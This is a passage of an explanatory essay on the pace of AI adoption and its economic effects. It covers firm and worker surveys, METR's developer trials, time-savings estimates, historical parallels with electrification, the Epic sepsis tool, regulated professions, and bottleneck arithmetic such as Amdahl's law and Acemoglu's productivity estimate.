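| McKinsey's respondents in 97 countries (Benaich) | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

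The Census Bureau's figure is the lowest partly because its survey counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026. Weighting firms by number of employees raised the share to 32%, and among very large firms in information, finance and professional services it was 60% to 70%. The Bureau's sample is by far the most representative of the four, though only about 10% of the businesses it contacted for that study replied.

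Rankings of AI adoption can reverse depending on whether surveys cover workers or firms. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, point out that the United States is ahead of Europe in surveys of workers but behind it in surveys of firms.

Survey wording also affects the measured rate of AI use. From 2023 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. When the Bureau then asked about "any of its business functions" instead, the figure rose to about 18%. An accountant who drafts letters with a chatbot might reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

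In September 2025, shortly before that change, a chart by the investment firm Apollo seemed to show AI use falling from about 14% to 12% among companies with 250 or more employees. A year later, Willison's (2026) update in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* showed that use among these companies, as measured by the new question, had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The dip was either noise or very brief. Willison also found that the Bureau had reworded the question again because of an executive order. Since 19 October 2026, it has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly known as AI. Later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

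Firms have predicted their own adoption of AI fairly well. Early in 2025, about 9% planned to use it within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption had reached the expected level by the end of June. In the survey that Bonney and colleagues analysed, 22% expected to be using AI by autumn 2026, and 24.6% actually were. Adoption is growing steadily and quickly, but nothing here suggests that businesses are being pushed to adopt AI faster than they intended.

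*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms with AI used it in no more than three functions, most often in sales and marketing. They rarely used it in production, distribution or purchasing. Two thirds said that AI only helped workers with their tasks, without replacing any tasks or creating new ones.

### The comparison with the PC and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists behind the St. Louis and Harvard figures, find that Americans took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. Use of generative AI at work reached about 44% in roughly three and a half years, compared with about ten years for PCs.

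The comparison is good evidence that access no longer holds people back. In the 1980s a PC cost a month's wages or more, and someone had to deliver it and install the software. ChatGPT was free and worked on devices that people already owned, though those devices had taken decades to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this difference. When people adopted dial-up internet, prices fell slowly and users learned as they went, whereas AI companies now release a new capability to everyone on the same day. The pressure to decide at once makes adoption feel like "a tsunami", they write, even if most people decide against it most of the time.

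User counts also don't measure how much each technology did for its users. A clerk who worked at a computer all day in 1990 and a clerk who asks a chatbot two questions a week each count as one user. Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, argues that adoption has so far followed an entirely ordinary pattern, in which a few enthusiasts experiment, others watch them, and most people wait until a tool is plainly useful. He does not doubt that AI will become useful to most people, and he thinks it has already proved itself in historical research.

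The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, then fell to 40.5% in August 2026. The survey covers about 3,500 workers each quarter, and sampling error alone would not usually cause a fall that large, but a single summer survey is limited evidence. Comparing August 2024 with August 2026 avoids any seasonal effect and shows a rise of seven or eight percentage points.

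AI use per user has grown less than the number of users. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers who used AI in the past week rose by 39%, from 28.2% to 39.2%. The share of all working hours spent with AI rose by 54%, from 4.1% to 6.3%. If users work average hours, the average user went from about 5.8 hours with AI in a 40-hour week to about 6.4. Most of the growth in hours therefore came from new users. New users probably use AI less at first, which lowers the average, so experienced users may have increased their use by more than this.

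Bick and his colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses generative AI. But fewer than 3% of the tasks in the study are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job. Use is also high in some surprising occupations. For example, AI is used by 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers, whose jobs involve more planning and communication than outsiders might expect.

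Among workers doing similar work, age, education and sex explain little of the difference in how many tasks they use AI for. Experience explains more, since people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. This supports the normal technology thesis, which includes a learning curve among the limits on the speed of adoption. It also implies that use will deepen even if the models don't improve, as the many recent beginners gain experience.

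### What usage logs and revenue can show

AI companies' logs record what users type, so they do not depend on users' memories. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that experienced Claude users brought it more valuable tasks and got successful answers more often. It also found that programming was moving from chats, where a person directs each step, to automated processes that connect directly to the model. Surveys that ask workers how many hours they spend using AI may miss this automated use because no one is directing each step.

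Chat logs also have gaps. OpenAI publishes data up to September 2026, but only from accounts that individuals manage, which leaves out those that employers buy for their staff. AI companies also usually don't know a user's occupation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that methods based on chat logs assign too many conversations to generic activities that could belong to almost any job. Logs also don't show what AI changes outside a user's sessions, which is why Anthropic (2026) started surveying its users in April.

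Those who believe that adoption is fast often point to revenue. OpenAI said in early 2026 that its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. People can easily exaggerate their AI use in a survey, but they are unlikely to keep paying for a tool they have abandoned. Payments have also spread to ordinary businesses. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) shows that the share of businesses using Ramp that pay for AI has risen steadily since late 2022 and passed one half by September 2026.

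Revenue is good evidence that many buyers expect AI to be worth its price, but poor evidence of how many people use it or how deeply. One programmer who runs several agents all day can use more tokens than hundreds of colleagues who ask a chatbot for an occasional summary, and the token demand Sevilla described may come largely from such people. Newer models also write far more tokens for the same request, so customers who pay by the token may spend more without doing more work. In Ramp's data, by contrast, a company with one cheap subscription counts as much as a company that has rebuilt its whole customer service around AI.

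Firms buy some AI products as experiments, and Vinsel compares these purchases to the things people buy, find useless and leave in the garage. Years of sales growth are some evidence that AI is useful, because firms eventually cancel contracts for products they find useless. But a firm can also renew a contract because it fears falling behind or because a few employees rely on the product heavily. Finding out whether AI saves time requires comparing work done with it and without it.

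### Trials with and without AI

In early 2025 METR tested how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

The result became famous, and METR tried to update it with a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It published the outcome in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

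| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the original 16 | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

For the developers who took part twice, the estimate moved by 37 points in under a year. But both new intervals include zero, and METR does not trust the figures because so many developers now disliked working without AI that the experiment no longer measured what it was meant to.

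Some developers refused to take part in METR's study because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

The more AI helps with a task, the more likely developers are to keep it out of the experiment. In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten one-hour tasks. AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the other seven, so it cuts the total from 10 hours to 8.5, a saving of 15%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the experiment, the researchers will find no saving.

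METR thinks its new estimates are probably too low for this reason. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some of the same people. Working time was also hard to measure, because developers often switched to a different task while an agent worked. METR estimated an overall speedup of about 6%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data to see how the effect varied, and found speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer. Its overall estimate was 20%, but that rests on assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high speedups and is not meant as a best guess.

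Without a trustworthy trial to rely on, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the version of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

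METR has reasons to think that even the lower numbers are too high. Its own staff, who know how badly the developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect on their work, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR was also able to inspect the published work of two people who claimed very large gains, and it saw no sign of those gains. Respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way, but developers in that trial were slower with AI. The survey and the trial covered mostly different people doing different work, so both results can be correct, but the trial is a reason to treat such memories with caution.

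AI had much clearer benefits in customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Beginners and weaker agents gained the most, in both speed and quality. The best and most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

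The support agents and METR's developers differed in ways that probably affected how much AI helped them. Support questions repeat, and a beginner can benefit immediately from answers like those of a skilled colleague. METR's developers seldom repeated tasks, and they knew their projects better than any model did in early 2025. A single figure for the productivity gain from AI would not describe either group.

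In late 2023 and 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to help, such as teaching, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time. The researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

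Apart from METR's survey of technical workers, all of these studies describe tools from 2025 or earlier. The support assistant relied on a model older than ChatGPT, and the Danish workers had ordinary chatbots, not agents. METR no longer believes that the 19% slowdown holds, though sceptics quote it as the current effect of AI. Nobody can give a firm figure for the current effect, and METR's experience suggests that it will become harder to measure, because the workers who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it for an experiment.

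### Two per cent of all hours

The worker surveys give a rough total for the United States. If 40% of workers use AI and each saves 5% of their hours, AI saves 2% of all working hours, which is close to the tracker's estimate of 2.1% for August 2026. In a 40-hour week, a typical user saves two hours, and the average across all workers, including those who don't use AI, is about 48 minutes.

The Census Bureau's household survey provides an independent check. Among workers who had used AI in the previous week, 25% said it had saved them less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours, and 15% more than four. Another 10% said it had saved them no time, and 3% said they had lost time. If we use the midpoint of each band and assume six hours for the highest, the average is about two hours per user. Averaged across all workers, this is again about 2% of a normal week.

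Both figures depend on people's own estimates, which the developers in METR's study got badly wrong. More surveys of the same kind will not remove a shared bias. The time saved per hour of use has also hardly changed. The St. Louis Fed estimates that workers saved about 23 minutes for each hour they spent with AI in 2024 and 21 minutes in the second quarter of 2026, although the models improved greatly over that period. New users and less suitable tasks may have held the average down, but the surveys contain no sign yet that better models save the typical user more time.

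More users alone cannot greatly increase the total time AI saves. If every worker in the country used AI and saved 5% of their hours, the total saving would be 5% of all work hours. For it to reach 20%, the average worker would have to save a full day each week.

In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 20,000 American workers in the summer of 2026. A third said that AI saved them at least an hour a week, and 9% said eight hours or more. That 9% accounted for over half of the hours saved. Even if each answer is counted at the lowest value in its band, AI saves workers at least 2.4% of a 40-hour week on average, somewhat more than the other surveys imply. The sample came from online panels rather than a random draw, which may explain part of the difference.

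The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the pace, so it would find this uneven pattern encouraging. The average saving of one hour in fifty is a poor guide to future savings if the 9% are just early adopters, but others may never follow them if their jobs are unusual. Savings are concentrated in jobs that consist mostly of text and code. In information and technology, 74% of workers save at least an hour a week, compared with 26% in health care and social assistance and 20% in hospitality.

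Time savings have also not yet led to more output. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Gallup found that 65% of employees in organisations with AI thought it had helped their own productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked.

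Employers seem to notice when enough people use AI. Lazer and colleagues asked workers whether their employer had expected more of them since AI became available. The share who said yes was 25% where only a few people used AI and 66% where almost everyone did.

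## Why organisations and regulated professions change slowly

Most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said their firms used AI, yet nine in ten had seen no effect on productivity or employment. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow similarly remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David used the history of the electric motor to explain this puzzle in 1990. Narayanan uses the same history in his World Bank slides to explain why AI will take time to change firms.

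### Electric motors in steam-age factories

A nineteenth-century factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned iron shafts along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the shafts turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were working, and that one breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required.

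Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. For years, most only replaced the engine with an electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor near the old steam engines drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. Later, firms gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Finally, they adopted "unit drive", a separate motor for every machine, which made the shafts unnecessary. Firms could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the others.

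Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery around 1900, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the share at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. For about thirty years before 1919, American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

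David and Wright attribute much of the delay to the old factories, which still worked too well to scrap. They also give two causes that had little to do with how firms organised themselves. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when regional utilities built large power stations and regulatory changes freed them from town councils. After war and new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to rebuild.

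Two of these obstacles are much weaker for AI. A firm that adopts it rarely has to abandon a building, and a new model reaches customers everywhere on the day of its release. But firms still have to redesign jobs around the technology. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same forms, meetings and approvals is in the same position as the Taftville mill. The history of electrification is therefore a good reason to expect a delay, though it is a poor guide to whether that delay will last five years or forty.

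### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning work costs money before it earns any, and national statistics mostly miss what the money buys. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out how this distorts the figures. Economists usually calculate productivity growth as the part of output growth that extra capital and labour cannot explain:

gA = gY - sK gK - sL gL

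Here gY, gK and gL are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and sK and sL are the shares of income that go to capital and labour. The remainder, gA, is productivity growth. Training, new procedures and reorganised departments are also a kind of capital, but statisticians count very little of it.

Suppose 100 workers produce 1,000 units a year. In the first year with a new technology, ten of them spend all their time redesigning the process, so output falls to 900. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the firm has also produced a better process. The next year, all 100 return to production and make 1,100 units. Measured productivity rises by 22%, more than twice the true improvement of 10% since the start. On a graph, the measurement error first dips and then rises, like a J.

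Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate the hidden capital from share prices. If investors value a company at far more than its buildings and equipment would cost to replace, the economists treat part of the difference as the value of its uncounted training and procedures. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) calculated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level once they included the hidden capital associated with computer hardware and software. The method depends on investors being right, so if they are too optimistic about a technology, it overstates the hidden capital.

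The J-curve is also hard to test with national figures alone, because low productivity growth today could precede a boom or mean that the technology will never raise productivity. By February 2026 Brynjolfsson thought the boom had started, and he saw the doubling of US productivity growth in 2025 as a sign that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the curve (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns against this reading and points out that the Congressional Budget Office has already added AI gains to its forecasts. Brynjolfsson's own model gives another reason for caution, because measured growth in a harvest phase overstates true growth.

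Data on individual firms are more informative. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau surveys of tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses in 2017 and 2021. At first, plants were 1.33% less productive for each additional standard deviation on the study's index of AI use. A second method, meant to isolate the causal effect, gave a loss of about 44%, but only for businesses on the margin of adopting AI, and the researchers do not regard it as typical.

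Alongside these losses, unfinished goods piled up, and firms cut jobs and bought robots to fit the new system. About half of the loss at older plants came as they abandoned management practices that had worked well. "AI isn't plug-and-play", McElheran told MIT Sloan. Among surviving firms, early adopters later grew faster on average.

The study covers the years before ChatGPT, when industrial AI mostly meant systems that predict demand or spot defects in photographs. A chatbot disrupts a production line much less, so the dip may be shallower with today's tools, at least until firms start to rebuild their operations around them.

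### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where errors do serious harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of the organisations still used regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked variables. None used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion in these fields "lags decades behind innovation", largely for safety reasons.

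Their main example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, released the tool in 2018. It gives every patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the tool missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was correct. Epic disputed the findings.

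Part of the dispute was about how to define sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which hospitals assign to get paid, while the Michigan team used clinical signs. A member of that team said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition had little meaning for doctors or patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) mention another likely fault in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The tool treated an order for antibiotics as a warning sign, but a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. A model that relies on such orders can score well in testing without giving the doctor any new information.

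Conditions in hospitals also change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, within a month of its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction tool in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, and it beat the first version in all four. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested it without local adjustment at three hospitals near Boston and found that the result depended on the counting method (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). Most studies judge the tool once per stay, by the patient's highest score. But the tool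 produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to respond to the alerts as they come.

In the table, accuracy is the chance that a case with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

| Version and place | Counted by | Accuracy | False alerts per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Michigan (2021) | Hospital stay | 0.63 | about 7 |
| First, four health systems | Hospital stay | 0.65 to 0.84 | 6 to 13 |
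| Second, four health systems | Hospital stay | 0.82 to 0.92 | 3 to 7 |
| Second, Boston area | Hospital stay | 0.86 | 6 |
| Second, Boston area | Each prediction | 0.62 | 24 |

The sepsis tool supports the thesis less neatly than "AI as Normal Technology" suggests. Hospitals installed the first version widely before outsiders had tested it, and Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly adopt such tools without checking them on their own patients. Hospitals were slow, however, to move to the better version. In August 2025, three years after it came out, 95 health care organisations used it and more than 100 still used the old one.

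Payment rules can also slow hospitals' adoption of AI. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu explain that when insurers pay for each procedure, a tool that prevents complications can cost the hospital money, because healthier patients need fewer treatments. A more accurate model would increase that loss. The same tool earns money under contracts that reward good results.

### Radiology and self-driving cars

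Radiology looked easy to automate because radiologists work with digital images. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. By 2025 American regulators had cleared hundreds of programs for reading scans, but hospitals were still struggling to hire enough radiologists.

One reason is that most of these programs look for a single problem, such as a bleed in the brain, while a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong. Radiologists also compare scans with the patient's history, advise other doctors, perform some procedures and take legal responsibility for the report. A program that finds the bleed sooner helps the patient, but someone still has to read the rest of the scan.

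Both sides can cite radiology as evidence, because narrow software and liability have both limited adoption so far. The first is a limit on capability and the second is external to the technology. Radiology will be a much better test once a general model can read any scan as well as a specialist. If hospitals still require a radiologist's signature on every report years after that, the obstacle will clearly be institutional.

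Self-driving cars show how safety risks can slow development itself. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast them with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with no risk to anyone. Self-driving cars also improve through a loop, in which better software can drive in harder conditions and so collects more useful data. But because a crash can kill, developers could expand each round of testing only a little, and the loop took two decades.

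Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. Waymo, which grew out of it, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it was selling rides in several other large cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles. Its rival Cruise lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year. A single accident can undo years of progress. But Waymo took about eleven years to open in its first city and only five more to reach the others, which suggests that diffusion can go much faster than development once a system works.

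Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to knowledge about society, which AI may gain only through slow and costly experiments on people and organisations. The AI Futures Project answers that people already have hundreds of millions of conversations with ChatGPT a day, and that a model good enough at learning from data could discover a great deal from them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* mentions a related suggestion, that an AI system with superhuman programming skill might acquire general abilities, such as planning, that transfer to other fields with little feedback. If so, developers could build each generation of AI without waiting for the previous one to be widely used. Under either suggestion, a regulator of driverless cars would still want evidence from real roads, however quickly the software learned.

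### Faster lawyers on both sides

Success in a lawsuit depends on doing better than the other side. A simple economic model of contests shows how this could lead to the arms race between lawyers that Narayanan and Kapoor mention in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

Suppose two sides are fighting over a sum V. One produces x arguments and the other y, each argument costs c, and the first side's chance of winning is x/(x + y). It gains by adding arguments until one more costs as much as it is expected to win. When both sides do this, each produces

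x = V/(4c)

and spends V/4. In a dispute over $400,000, each side spends $100,000. If AI halves the cost of an argument, both sides produce twice as many and still spend $100,000. Their chances stay at one half, the clients save nothing, and the judge has twice as much to read.

A lawyer whose opponent uses AI has a strong reason to use it too, so AI could spread very fast through litigation and still do little for clients. Counting users would then show rapid progress, even if settling a dispute cost as much as before.

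Real litigation differs from the arms-race model because courts can limit the length of filings and better arguments may lead to fairer decisions. Much legal work, such as drafting a will or checking a lease, has no opponent, so a cheaper service saves the client money without prompting another party to spend more. People who could not afford a lawyer may gain the most. The arms-race argument is therefore good for lawsuits between well-funded parties but weak for the legal profession as a whole.

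### Professionals who do not ask permission

Scott Alexander, who wrote the AI Futures Project's reply to the Princeton essay, considers sepsis tools and crime predictions relics of the 2010s, when an institution had to buy a specialised system, connect it to its records and train its staff. He argues that language models require none of these steps. He cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Alexander, a doctor, says the 76% figure feels right to him.

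He also doubts that people are as cautious as the essay assumes. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Its developers briefly took it down, and after they restored it, millions of people kept asking it factual questions. He adds that even the White House may have used a chatbot to set tariffs in April 2025, since the rates followed a formula that four popular models recommended when asked, though the government denied it.

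Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because they felt that his reply mostly did not address their argument. They answered in general terms that most tasks are mundane even in risky professions, and that asking a chatbot for a second opinion is a sensible way to catch errors. Doctors who do so still make the decision, and malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage them from leaving it to the chatbot.

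Alexander's 76% and the American Medical Association's 12% for second opinions on a diagnosis cannot both describe the same behaviour. The surveys probably asked different doctors different questions, and neither figure measures how often using AI changed a doctor's plan. Alexander makes a fair point that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, because one question can alter a treatment, but the number of people who have ever asked a question is no better a measure.

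He is right on the narrower point that professionals have adopted AI without waiting for their institutions, which a theory of diffusion based on hospital purchasing would have missed. But they mostly use it for advice. A doctor with a chatbot still sees patients one at a time, in appointments of the usual length, and bills for them in the usual way, much as factories installed electric motors but kept their overhead shafts. The doctor would need the consent of the hospital, the insurer and the regulator to let AI renew prescriptions or discharge patients by itself.

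### Whether AI can remove the obstacles

Alexander also argues that AI can do much of the integration itself. He expects it to help even with building robots and refitting factories, and he thinks superintelligence could persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

AI can do some of this work, and programming agents have already made it cheaper to connect one computer system to another. But in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor could still point to OpenAI's "forward deployed engineers", whom the company sends to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to make its models useful. They take this as a sign that AI companies now accept the hard work of fostering adoption. Models have improved a lot since then, so the example is weaker evidence about what agents can do today.

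The sepsis tool gives a better idea of which delays AI could shorten. A hospital has to choose the score at which the alarm sounds, and the score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 among the four systems Wong and colleagues studied. An agent could do the analysis for that choice in an afternoon, but it would need records of real patients. Sepsis occurred in only about 3% of visits, so collecting enough cases takes time. Emory Healthcare, which has six hospitals, supplied two months of data, and Oregon Health & Science University supplied more than 17 months. AI could therefore remove much of the labour and some of the waiting, and large hospital groups would benefit first.

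Some obstacles also involve no technical work that an agent could take over. Narayanan and Kapoor note that American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Alexander's answer depends on an AI system far more persuasive than any official or lobbyist, and nobody can test that claim with 2026 systems.

### New firms and competing states

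If old firms cannot change, new ones may replace them. Electrification offers some support for this, because the gains of the 1920s came largely from new plants designed for electric power. McElheran and colleagues also found that young firms coped better with AI than old ones, especially growth-oriented start-ups. A young firm has fewer habits to unlearn and no old system to keep running while it adopts AI.

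But the advantage was modest. Among younger plants, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity over four years. A lead that small does not quickly drive established companies out of business. Large firms also have an advantage, since AI at one site seemed to raise productivity at the company's other sites. The 40% estimate for that effect comes from the same kind of method as the 44% loss and deserves as much caution.

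New firms built around today's AI agents may open a far wider gap with incumbents, and little would stop them in software or marketing. Incumbents in regulated professions are better protected. A new hospital needs licences and contracts with insurers, and most American states still allow only lawyers to own law firms. Entrants in these fields have to change the rules before they can beat the incumbents.

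Governments might change those rules for fear of falling behind other countries. The AI Futures Project points out that the US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in the summer of 2025, more than a year earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Alexander cites a survey of government employees in which 51% used AI daily or several times a week. Armed forces can adopt a technology on their own authority, so rivalry between countries probably speeds up military use.

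Rivalry has had less visible effect on civilian rules. The European Union passed its AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, during the AI race between the United States and China. Narayanan and Kapoor see credible concerns that such rules are too onerous and could lead to "runaway bureaucracy". Regulation can also change in a technology's favour, as it did for electricity when the utilities escaped control by the towns. Even then, owners had to rebuild their factories before the cheaper power made much difference to their output.

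## How bottlenecks limit the gain in output

Even a firm that rebuilds its work around AI can go only as fast as the steps that AI leaves unchanged. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about machines with several processors, and engineers still use the resulting formula, Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes

1/((1 - p) + p/k)

times faster. Take a ten-hour job in which AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster. Eight hours shrink to 48 minutes, the other two hours stay as they were, and the job now takes 2.8 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the two hours would remain, so the job could never become more than five times faster.

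| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Whole job, if AI's part is ten times faster | Whole job, if AI's part is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 80% | 3.6 times faster | 5 times faster |
| 95% | 6.9 times faster | 20 times faster |
| 99% | 9.2 times faster | 100 times faster |

People who expect AI to take over 80% of a job and people who expect 99% both foresee a powerful technology, but the work left to humans would limit the gain in output to 5-fold in the first case and 100-fold in the second. Much of the economic dispute is about the small share of work that AI might not take over.

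### Drugs that still need trials

Kapoor and colleagues see the years that clinical trials take as a bottleneck in medicine, and Amdahl's law gives a way to calculate its effect. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, four for discovery and laboratory tests and eight for trials and approval. If AI makes the first stage ten times faster, the drug arrives after 8.4 years, so the whole process is only about 1.4 times faster.

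Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes, but the number of new drugs that arrive each year also matters for health care. Companies can test many drugs at once. If one drug in ten now succeeds in trials, and AI picks better candidates so that two in ten succeed, the same number of trials yields twice as many medicines, though the first of them would still take more than eight years.

AI could also shorten parts of the trials, such as finding patients and preparing documents. Other parts are slow because researchers have to wait for the result. To learn whether a pill prevents heart attacks over five years, they have to follow patients for five years, unless an earlier sign, such as a blood test result, predicts the outcome well enough. Computer simulation could replace some of this waiting, but researchers would first have to check the simulations against real trials.

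### Acemoglu's multiplication

The same reasoning applies to a whole economy, with costs in place of hours. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain in productivity is roughly the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving on them. If packing makes up 5% of a bakery's costs and becomes 20% cheaper, the bakery's total costs fall by 1%.

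Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, first released the estimate in 2024. He started from the roughly 20% of tasks that researchers considered exposed to AI, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or about 4.6% of all tasks. He assumed that AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%, the average from two experiments with AI assistants. Labour accounts for a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving on each affected task was about 14%.

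0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Productivity would therefore be about 0.66% higher after ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Readers can redo the multiplication with other inputs.

| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14% | 0.66% |
| 20% | 14% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% |
| 40% | 30% | 12% |

The first input is out of date. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, and the estimate of exposed tasks predates today's agents. In the second quarter of 2026, American workers already spent 6.3% of their hours using generative AI, although hours are not quite the same as tasks weighted by cost. The estimated saving has held up better. Workers report saving about 21 minutes for each hour they spend with AI, so a job that would have taken 81 minutes takes 60, a cut of 26%. Agents that do a whole task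 alone could save much more.

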